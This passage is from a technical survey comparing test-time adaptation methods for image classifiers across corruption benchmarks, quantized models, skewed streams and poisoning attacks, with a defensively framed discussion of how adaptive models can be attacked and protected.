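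But TENT does not always collapse. When Wang and Wang tested it on 5,000 pictures per corruption, its accuracy on fog was 64.1%, slightly below the unadapted model's 65.8%. In *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Cygert and Masana report an average of 61.7% for TENT on the full benchmark. TENT probably did not collapse there either, because if fog had again been at 2.3%, the other 14 corruptions would have had to average 65.9%, over two points more than in Niu and colleagues' test. The outcome seems to depend on the learning rate, the length of the stream and the order of the corruptions. A developer could add a check that resets the model when it starts giving nearly every picture the same label.

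Gradient-based adaptation can avoid TENT's collapse. SAR, which also uses gradients but leaves out unreliable samples, reached 69.1% on fog and improved on the unadapted model for all 15 corruptions. FOA, which uses no gradients, did worse than no adaptation when run without its source statistics. The collapse should count against TENT, but SAR is a fairer representative of gradient-based adaptation, and FOA beat it by 3.6 points.

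Even that lead holds only on corrupted images. On the artistic images of ImageNet-R, the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 and the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, no method's accuracy collapsed. FOA averaged 63.0% across the three sets, CoTTA 62.9%, TENT 62.7% and SAR 62.4%. These differences are too small to show that one kind of method is better.

### Later comparisons at full precision

Wang and Wang also compared FOZO with four gradient methods in their continual test. One of them, DeYO, is a variant of entropy minimization that favours samples whose prediction depends on the object's shape.

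| Method | Uses gradients | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | Yes | 58.32 | 208 |
| SAR | Yes | 60.36 | 393 |
| DeYO | Yes | 60.76 | 282 |
| EATA | Yes | 61.35 | 218 |
| FOZO, 2 passes | No | 59.52 | 179 |
| FOA, 28 passes | No | 61.32 | 2,391 |
| ZOA, 28 passes | No | 61.75 | 2,405 |
| FOZO, 28 passes | No | 62.67 | 2,351 |

EATA matched FOA's accuracy in less than a tenth of the time. FOZO beat EATA by 1.3 points, but only with 28 passes, which took almost 11 times as long. When the two had similar time, EATA was 1.8 points ahead. A developer whose device has enough memory for EATA would have little reason to choose any of the forward-only methods in this table.

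About a third of FOZO's 1.3-point lead comes from frost, where it reached 68.5%. TENT, SAR and EATA fell below the unadapted model's 62.6% on this corruption. FOA, which like FOZO uses source statistics and a prompt, reached 67.2%. EATA beat FOZO on glass blur, 48.4% to 43.2%.

PACE has a clearer lead in its own paper. The table compares it with the best of TENT, CoTTA and SAR on two models and three datasets. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently. DomainNet-126 contains pictures of 126 classes in several styles, and the models were trained on real photographs before adapting to clip art, paintings and sketches.

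| Model | Dataset | No adaptation (%) | Best gradient method (%) | PACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 61.7 (TENT) | 67.0 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-R | 59.5 | 63.9 (TENT) | 64.5 |
| ViT-Base | DomainNet-126 | 53.1 | 62.0 (CoTTA) | 57.0 |
| DeiT-Base | ImageNet-C | 51.6 | 59.4 (SAR) | 62.7 |
| DeiT-Base | ImageNet-R | 52.8 | 57.4 (SAR) | 59.5 |
| DeiT-Base | DomainNet-126 | 60.2 | 60.7 (SAR) | 64.3 |

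PACE wins five of the six comparisons, but trails CoTTA by five points on DomainNet-126. Sójka and colleagues attribute that result to backpropagation and point out that CoTTA needs far more memory. Backpropagation cannot be the whole explanation, because TENT and SAR also use it and gained only 0.7 points each on the same model and dataset. CoTTA gained 8.9 points with ViT-Base but 0.2 with DeiT-Base.

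CoTTA, unlike the other two, updates every weight and learns from many altered copies of each image. These differences might help with a change of style, which moving the average activations back may not undo, but they would not explain why the benefit disappears with DeiT-Base. The settings may also have suited one model better, since Sójka and colleagues tuned the learning rates themselves where the original papers gave none.

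### Simulated gradients on a quantized model

Cha and colleagues simulated gradients for a 6-bit ViT-Base, which allows the same comparison on a quantized model. QuAR, which applies a simple correction to the activations, reached 54.4% accuracy with a single forward pass. SAR reached 49.8%, TENT 50.1% and EATA 52.8%, although these gradient-based methods use several times as much memory.

SPA reached 59.1%, 4.8 points more than QuAR and one point more than PACE, which used the same kind of 6-bit model with ten times as many images and up to 28 passes per batch. The best 6-bit result in these comparisons therefore comes from a gradient method, even though its gradients were only approximate. But SPA needed a full-precision component and 14.6 times as much memory as inference, which largely defeats the purpose of quantizing the model.

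The objective again seems to explain the gap between SPA and the other three gradient methods. TENT, SAR and EATA all minimize entropy, while SPA compares predictions across perturbed versions of each picture. On this model, changing the objective improved accuracy more than the choice between gradients and forward passes did. A forward-only method could in principle use SPA's objective, but each candidate would need a forward pass for every version of the picture.

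### Clean pictures and calibration

FOA keeps the model's weights frozen, so adaptation should be less likely to harm performance on images the model already handles well. Niu and colleagues tested this on the original, uncorrupted ImageNet images, where they also measured calibration error.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Calibration error, clean (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
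| No adaptation | 85.17 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| TENT | 84.80 | 3.9 | 18.5 |
| CoTTA | 83.91 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| SAR | 84.52 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| FOA | 85.11 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

On clean images, FOA lost 0.06 points of accuracy, TENT 0.37, SAR 0.65 and CoTTA 1.26. Niu and colleagues say FOA lost so little because it leaves the weights unchanged and pulls the features toward the source statistics.

The second reason gave FOA an unusual advantage here because its source statistics came from the same images used in this test. FOA was therefore steering toward their exact averages, a target the gradient methods did not have. Freezing the weights also does not guarantee a small drop in accuracy. QuAR freezes them too, and it lost 0.42 points on clean images at 8 bits, about as much as TENT lost at full precision.

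Frozen weights make adaptation easy to undo, because removing the prompt restores the original model exactly. TENT can offer nearly the same protection if the device keeps a copy of the original normalization parameters (about 150 kB) and writes them back when something goes wrong. CoTTA changes every weight, so its backup would be a second copy of the whole model.

The calibration results are stronger evidence for FOA. Even without fog, where TENT collapsed, calibration error was 13.2% for TENT and 3.1% for FOA. FOA also had a lower calibration error than SAR on every corruption except brightness. On ImageNet-Sketch, where the methods' accuracies were within 1.3 points, FOA's calibration error was 7.8%, compared with 16.5% to 22.8% for SAR, CoTTA and TENT. Calibration matters if the camera passes uncertain pictures to a person, because an overconfident model would pass on too few.

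All three gradient methods improved calibration on clean images, and SAR had the lowest calibration error of any method. The unadapted model was probably underconfident on these images, so making it more confident helped. On corrupted images, the same push toward confidence can make the model overconfident and worsen calibration.

Niu and colleagues mainly credit the source statistics for FOA's good calibration. Their controlled experiments support this, but the choice of parameters also seems to matter:

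| Numbers adapted | Objective | Optimizer | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization parameters | Entropy | Gradient descent | 18.5 |
| Normalization parameters | Entropy and statistics | Gradient descent | 7.9 |
| Prompt | Entropy and statistics | Gradient descent | 3.7 |
| Prompt | Entropy and statistics | CMA-ES | 3.3 |

Adding the statistics cuts the calibration error by more than half, and switching to a prompt roughly halves it again. The optimizer makes little difference. The combination with the highest accuracy, 70.5%, is therefore not the best calibrated. A prompt may be less able to inflate the model's confidence, in which case the limitation that lowers its accuracy also improves its calibration.

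A low calibration error is only useful alongside good accuracy. When CMA-ES searched the normalization parameters with the full objective, the calibration error was 5.8% because the model's accuracy was near chance and its confidence was also low.

### Why papers disagree

The same method can score several points higher in one paper than in another, even with the same model and corruptions. The papers use batches of 64, but they differ in how many images they take from each corruption, whether they reset the model between corruptions, and how many passes they allow.

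| Paper | Batches per corruption | Reset between corruptions | Passes per batch for FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 782 | Yes | 28 |
| Sójka and colleagues | 782 | No | 28 |
| Wang and Wang | 79 | No | 2 or 28 |
| Cha and colleagues, main test | 79 | Yes | 2 |

Three of these papers report results for a full-precision ViT-Base, which can be set side by side:

| Method | 79 batches, no resets (%) | 782 batches, no resets (%) | 782 batches, resets (%) |
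|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| TENT | 58.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| SAR | 60.4 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| CoTTA | – | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 58.6 | 61.5 | – |
| ZOA, 28 passes | 61.8 | 66.3 | – |
| FOA, 28 passes | 61.3 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

The unadapted model does equally well in all three columns, so the smaller image sample is not harder, but it gave the adapted models less time to learn. FOA's lead over SAR is 1.0 points on the short streams and about 3.5 on the long ones, with or without resets. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether 28-pass search beats gradients therefore comes from differences in stream length. Neither of the longer tests includes EATA, the best gradient method on the short streams.

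Resets have less consistent effects. A method that isn't reset starts each corruption with whatever it learned from the previous one, which can help or hurt. Without resets, FOA lost 1.3 points, SAR 1.2 and CoTTA 3.3, while TENT gained 2.1. These figures come from two papers, so other settings may have contributed. They are no evidence that frozen weights protect FOA better than SAR's safeguards protect SAR. Tests that repeat all 15 corruptions for five or ten rounds would be better for detecting slow damage, but those by Sójka and colleagues and by Cha and colleagues include no gradient methods.

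The effect of the number of passes also depends on the length of the stream, and this interaction determines whether QuAR or FOA is more accurate. Cha and colleagues tested FOA with either the full stream or 28 passes, but never both. Niu and colleagues used both, and the table adds their result, 55.8%. All figures are for a 6-bit ViT-Base with resets.

| Method | Passes per batch | 79 batches (%) | 782 batches (%) |
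|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| QuAR | 1 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| FOA | 2 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| ZOA | 2 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| FOA | 28 | 52.3 | 55.8 |

FOA gained almost nothing from a stream ten times as long when it used two passes, but with 28 passes it gained 3.5 points and overtook QuAR. The last figure comes from a different paper, but the quantization tool is the same and the unadapted models differ by only 0.1 points. At 8 bits, 28-pass FOA also trailed QuAR on the short streams (59.0% against 60.4%) and led on the long ones.

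Methods that compute a correction directly gain almost nothing more after a short stream, because a few batches are enough to estimate the means and standard deviations they need. QuAR's accuracy over the first five batches of a corruption was 53.3%, about one point below its final average. FOA improves its prompt by trial and error, with one update per batch, so 79 batches give it only 79 updates. It still helps early on, mainly because of the activation shift. Niu and colleagues stopped FOA after various numbers of images and measured its accuracy on the whole test set. It was already more accurate than the unadapted model after fewer than 200 images.

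However, a long stream does not always favour the search. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,899 drawings, enough for almost 800 batches, yet QuAR still beat 28-pass FOA on it by 45.7% to 43.6% at 6 bits. On ImageNet-R, with 30,000 pictures, FOA led by 56.8% to 56.6%. Accuracy evidently also depends on how well each correction suits the particular shift.

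## Small batches, skewed classes and hostile inputs

In most of these tests, pictures arrive in shuffled batches of 64, with every class equally common and only one corruption at a time. A camera at a bus stop might process pictures one at a time, most of them of buses. This matters because nearly all forward-only methods compare statistics of the incoming pictures with those of clean ones. They try to remove any difference as if corruption had caused it, even when it only reflects which pictures happened to arrive.

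Suppose a model reduces each picture to one number and answers "dog" if the number is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Clean dogs average 1 and clean cats −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the source mean is 0 for equal numbers of each. A simple correction subtracts the mean of the current batch. If the numbers are normally distributed, the result depends on the mix of animals:

| Share of dogs in the batch | Mean of the batch | Dogs classified as cats after the correction |
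|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

None of these pictures is damaged. Restoring the standard deviation as well would make the results slightly worse. In the all-dog batch, it would multiply the numbers by 3.5, which would leave the answers unchanged but raise the model's confidence in the wrong ones.

A batch of one picture always contains a single class, so small batches cause the same problem as skewed classes. An attacker who can add pictures to the batch can also shift its mean.

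### One picture at a time

A running mean is enough for FOA's activation shift to work on single pictures, but it can misdirect the prompt search. Niu and colleagues avoid this with FOA-I, a variant that updates the prompt once every $I$ pictures and computes the fitness over all of them. They tested it on Gaussian noise, where the unadapted ViT-Base has an accuracy of 56.8% and TENT reaches 60.3% with batches of 64.

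| Pictures between updates ($I$) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 |
| Calibration error (%) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

With $I = 64$, FOA-I matches ordinary FOA with batches of 64. Shorter intervals do slightly better, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of updates. Over 50,000 images, $I = 4$ allows 12,500 updates and $I = 64$ allows 782. This sixteenfold increase adds only 0.6 points, probably because each update relies on less accurate statistics. The mean of four images is typically off by half a standard deviation. The ranking of the 28 candidates is still useful because they are all scored on the same four images.

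FOZO does worse with small batches. On the same corruption, Wang and Wang measured 60.9% with batches of 4, 62.3% with 32 and 61.2% with 128. They attribute the drop at 4 to noisy statistics and gradient estimates, and suggest that very large batches smooth away useful detail. The settings may also contribute, because FOZO sums entropy over the batch and takes steps proportional to the difference in loss, so smaller batches mean smaller steps unless someone raises the learning rate. FOA avoids this because it only ranks candidates. Niu and colleagues also adjust the weight of the statistics to the batch size.

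QuAR's accuracy hardly depends on batch size. When Cha and colleagues varied the batch size from 1 to 128 on a 6-bit ViT-Base, accuracy stayed between 54.3% and 54.5%. QuAR averages its statistics over all batches so far, and at the intermediate points even a single image provides 197 tokens to compute a spread from.

Each picture has only one final CLS token, so the token's spread within a batch of one is zero, and dividing by a value near zero would produce an enormous correction. QuAR prevents this by limiting how far it can stretch a channel. With single pictures, accuracy was 54.3% with the limit and 53.3% without it.

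Adaptive quantile recalibration has no such protection, because it estimates whole distributions from the current batch alone. In a reimplementation by Cha and colleagues, its accuracy on one image at a time was 18.7%, compared with 47.8% for the unadapted model.

### Skewed classes and mixed corruptions

Niu and colleagues also tested FOA on a stream of images sorted by class and on one that mixed all 15 corruptions. The table shows accuracy, with calibration error in parentheses, both in percent.

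| Stream | FOA | SAR | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one corruption at a time | 66.3 (3.2) | 62.7 (7.0) | 59.6 (18.5) |
| In class order | 62.1 (6.6) | 60.8 (7.5) | 60.2 (17.7) |
| Mixed corruptions | 62.0 (4.9) | 61.4 (14.8) | 56.9 (29.2) |

FOA is the most accurate on all three streams, but class order reduces its accuracy the most, by 4.2 points. SAR loses 1.9 points and TENT gains 0.6. On a vision transformer, TENT's loss is computed separately for each picture, so the mix of classes affects it only indirectly. FOA's fitness function compares the batch with statistics from all 1,000 classes. With 50 pictures per class, a sorted batch of 64 contains only two or three classes, so the search favours prompts that make the batch look like a mixture of all the classes. Class order should affect the activation shift less, because its running mean covers roughly the last 19 batches, or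 about 24 classes.

Mixed corruptions are difficult because a single correction has to serve all of them. In the example with one number per picture, suppose fog lowers every value by 1.2 and glare raises it by 1.2. Foggy dogs average −0.2 and cats in glare average 0.2, so the model gets most of both wrong. If fog and glare are equally common, the mean is still 0 and the correction does nothing. Detecting shifts between batches would not help, since every batch contains the same mixture. FOA's lead over SAR shrinks to 0.6 points on the mixed stream, although FOA is still much better calibrated.

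Cha and colleagues tested class imbalance more systematically on the 6-bit model. At each step, their sampler makes one class more likely than each of the others by a chosen ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, that class fills about half of each batch, and at 500,000 the stream is almost sorted by class. FOA, FOZO and ZOA each used two forward passes per batch.

| Method | Ratio 1 (%) | Ratio 1,000 (%) | Ratio 500,000 (%) |
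|---|---|---|---|
| QuAR | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| ZOA | 52.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| NEO | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| FOA | 50.2 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| FOZO | 49.5 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| T3A | 48.7 | 48.2 | 47.2 |

FOA lost only 0.3 points here, compared with 4.2 in the test by Niu and colleagues. The models and samplers differ, but the number of candidates may be the main reason. A misleading fitness function can do less damage when the search has only two prompts to choose from instead of 28. The larger search also had more accuracy to lose.

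The gradient-based method SPA, which beat QuAR on shuffled pictures, became erratic on the almost sorted stream. Its three runs reached 53.9%, 47.9% and 56.1% accuracy, and on some blur corruptions its accuracy fell below 2%. Cha and colleagues point out that SPA has no filter to reject batches almost entirely of one class.

QuAR is stable because of how it estimates statistics. The next table compares variants that differ only in the statistics used for the intermediate corrections. The first two columns use shuffled streams of 5,000 images per corruption, and the last two use skewed streams of 50,000.

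| Statistics used | Batches of 64 (%) | Single pictures (%) | Ratio 1,000 (%) | Ratio 500,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current batch only | 52.4 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 23.9 |
| Running average including the current batch | 54.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Running average of earlier batches (QuAR) | 54.4 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 54.8 |

QuAR corrects each intermediate activation before adding the current batch to the average, so a batch full of bus images cannot distort its own correction. However, this makes QuAR slower to adapt to a new corruption. Accuracy on the first batch is 51.1%, compared with 53.1% if the average includes that batch.

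QuAR is less accurate when classes are skewed and pictures arrive one at a time. On a sorted stream of 5,000 pictures, accuracy was 54.2% with batches of 64 but 51.9% with single pictures. One likely reason is that QuAR starts its average from the source statistics and counts them as one batch. They weigh as much as 64 pictures when the batch size is 64, but only as much as one when pictures arrive singly, so the early averages then depend on a few pictures of the same class. Giving the source statistics more weight at the start would be a simple remedy to test.

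### Attacks on adaptive models

An ordinary adversarial attack alters a picture so that the model misclassifies it. If the model adapts to the pictures it receives, altered pictures can also change its answers to other people's pictures. Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* by manipulating a small part of the test data. As defences, they explored starting from a model trained to resist adversarial pictures and making the estimates of batch normalization statistics less sensitive to outliers.

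The severity of the threat depends on what the attacker knows. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work may have overstated it by assuming too strong an attacker, such as one with access to other users' pictures. Under more realistic assumptions, they found adaptive models more robust than researchers had believed.

However, some attacks need very little access. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that makes a continually adapting model collapse by reusing the model's own incorrect predictions. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, other users' pictures or the training data, and aims only to degrade accuracy on at least one class. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which many devices personalize a model while it is in use.

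*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more selective attack. In their setting, a shared service adapts on batches from several users. The attacker has a copy of the original model and can submit pictures, but cannot see other users' pictures and does not know which adaptation method the service uses. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch, while everything else looks normal.

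The tests covered five gradient-based methods, including TENT, EATA and SAR, on convolutional networks with batch normalization. The attack raised the share of pictures with the trigger that received the chosen label from at most 3.6% to between 67% and 97%, depending on the dataset, trigger and method. The overall distribution of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator who watches only for a surge in one class would probably miss the attack.

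Existing defences helped only partly. EATA and SAR discard images with uncertain predictions, but the attacker's images had lower entropy than ordinary ones and passed the filter. MedBN replaces the mean in batch normalization with the median, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. CoTTA's slowly changing average of the weights reduced the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to 41%.

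*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a newer defence, SAFER, and tests it on batches in which the share of adversarial images rises from 0% to 100%.

### What forward-only methods protect and leave open

No published attack appears to target FOA, ZOA, FOZO, PACE, NEO, QuAR or FORGE. The closest evidence concerns methods that simply replace batch normalization statistics, also without gradients. According to *FedPoisonTTP*, the attack by Wu and colleagues can hijack such methods, so avoiding backpropagation is not a defence in itself. For now, the vulnerability of the newer methods has to be inferred from how they work.

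The networks in these attacks use batch normalization with test statistics, which makes each picture's activations depend on the rest of the batch at many layers. A frozen vision transformer processes each picture separately, so an attacker can affect other users' predictions only through what the adaptation method adds, such as a running mean or a prompt.

With NEO or FOA's shift, an attacker's influence is limited. If an attacker supplies 5% of the pictures, the mean can move by at most 5% of the largest possible distance between two tokens. That distance is also limited if the software reads the token after the final normalization layer, which gives every token a fixed length before applying its learned scales and offsets. The shift adds the same amount to a class's score for every picture, so an attacker might use it to favour one class for everybody, but probably couldn't teach the model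 to react to a trigger.

Averaging slows an attack but doesn't remove it. Suppose an attacker supplies every picture in the first ten batches and then stops. After 90 clean batches, those pictures still make up 10% of NEO's equally weighted mean, but less than 0.01% of FOA's mean, which gives older batches less weight. A late attack affects FOA more, because a new batch has a weight of 10% in its mean and only about 1% in NEO's after 100 batches. An attacker who supplies a constant 5% of the pictures has the same long-run influence on both.

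QuAR applies its limit of 3 to how much it scales a channel, but it doesn't limit the offset it adds. It also corrects intermediate layers, so its effect differs between images and is harder to predict.

The search methods are vulnerable in a different way. In FOA, an attacker's pictures help decide which prompt wins, and everyone in the batch gets that prompt's predictions. The attacker can only influence a choice among 28 random candidates, and FOA uses only the rank of each candidate's loss, so an extreme loss has no extra effect. ZOA and FOZO take steps proportional to the difference in loss, so one unusual batch could cause a very large step. Capping that difference would be an easy precaution.

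Adaptation is easy to undo with all of these methods, but it is harder to know when to reset. A confidence check like FORGE's may not detect an attack whose images produce unusually confident predictions. ZOA and PACE also store past solutions, so a poisoned solution could be reused later if the reset doesn't clear them.

A shared service could avoid much of the problem by keeping separate statistics for each customer. This would take little memory with NEO or QuAR, but FOA would need a 42 MB covariance matrix for each customer. The separate estimates would also be worse, because one customer's stream is shorter and more skewed than everyone's combined.

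### Where the source statistics come from

A correction with the wrong target helps little, even with a perfect estimate of the stream. FOA and QuAR require clean images to set the target. Whoever quantizes the model already has such images, because choosing the quantizers' scales requires them, but someone who only downloads the model may have none. FORGE instead takes its targets from the batch normalization parameters, and NEO assumes a mean of zero.

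Niu and colleagues suggest using training pictures, or pictures that an automatic detector picks out as normal-looking. If the detector works on the live stream, however, mildly damaged pictures or a patient attacker could contaminate the target too.

FOA needs only about 32 pictures, but QuAR needs more. On the 6-bit model, Cha and colleagues varied the number of source pictures:

| Source pictures | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 12,800 |
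|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 |

Even with 512 pictures, accuracy was over five points higher than with no adaptation. The difference between the methods makes sense, because an error in FOA's target affects all candidates alike, while QuAR adds the error directly to the activations. Class coverage may matter as well as precision, since 512 pictures can include at most about half of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy was similar whether the pictures came from the validation set (54.4%) or the training set (54.1%).

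An unrepresentative set of source pictures is a bigger worry than a small one, because collecting more pictures in the same way does not fix it. In the example with dogs and cats, suppose three quarters of the source pictures were dogs. The target mean would be 0.5, and the correction would raise every value in a balanced, undamaged stream by 0.5. This would misclassify 4.8% of cats as dogs for as long as the device ran.

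The same happens if the source pictures are balanced but the camera's surroundings are not. Buses make up a larger share of a bus-stop camera's pictures than of ImageNet, so even in perfect weather a correct long-run average differs from the source mean. The camera's operators could record new source statistics from it on clear days, if they have checked that the model works well on those pictures.

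The statistics are also specific to one version of the model. Cha and colleagues recorded new ones for QuAR when they switched to another quantizer, and a developer who updates the model should do the same. The developer should also protect the statistics file as carefully as the weights, because anyone who can edit it can bias every later prediction.
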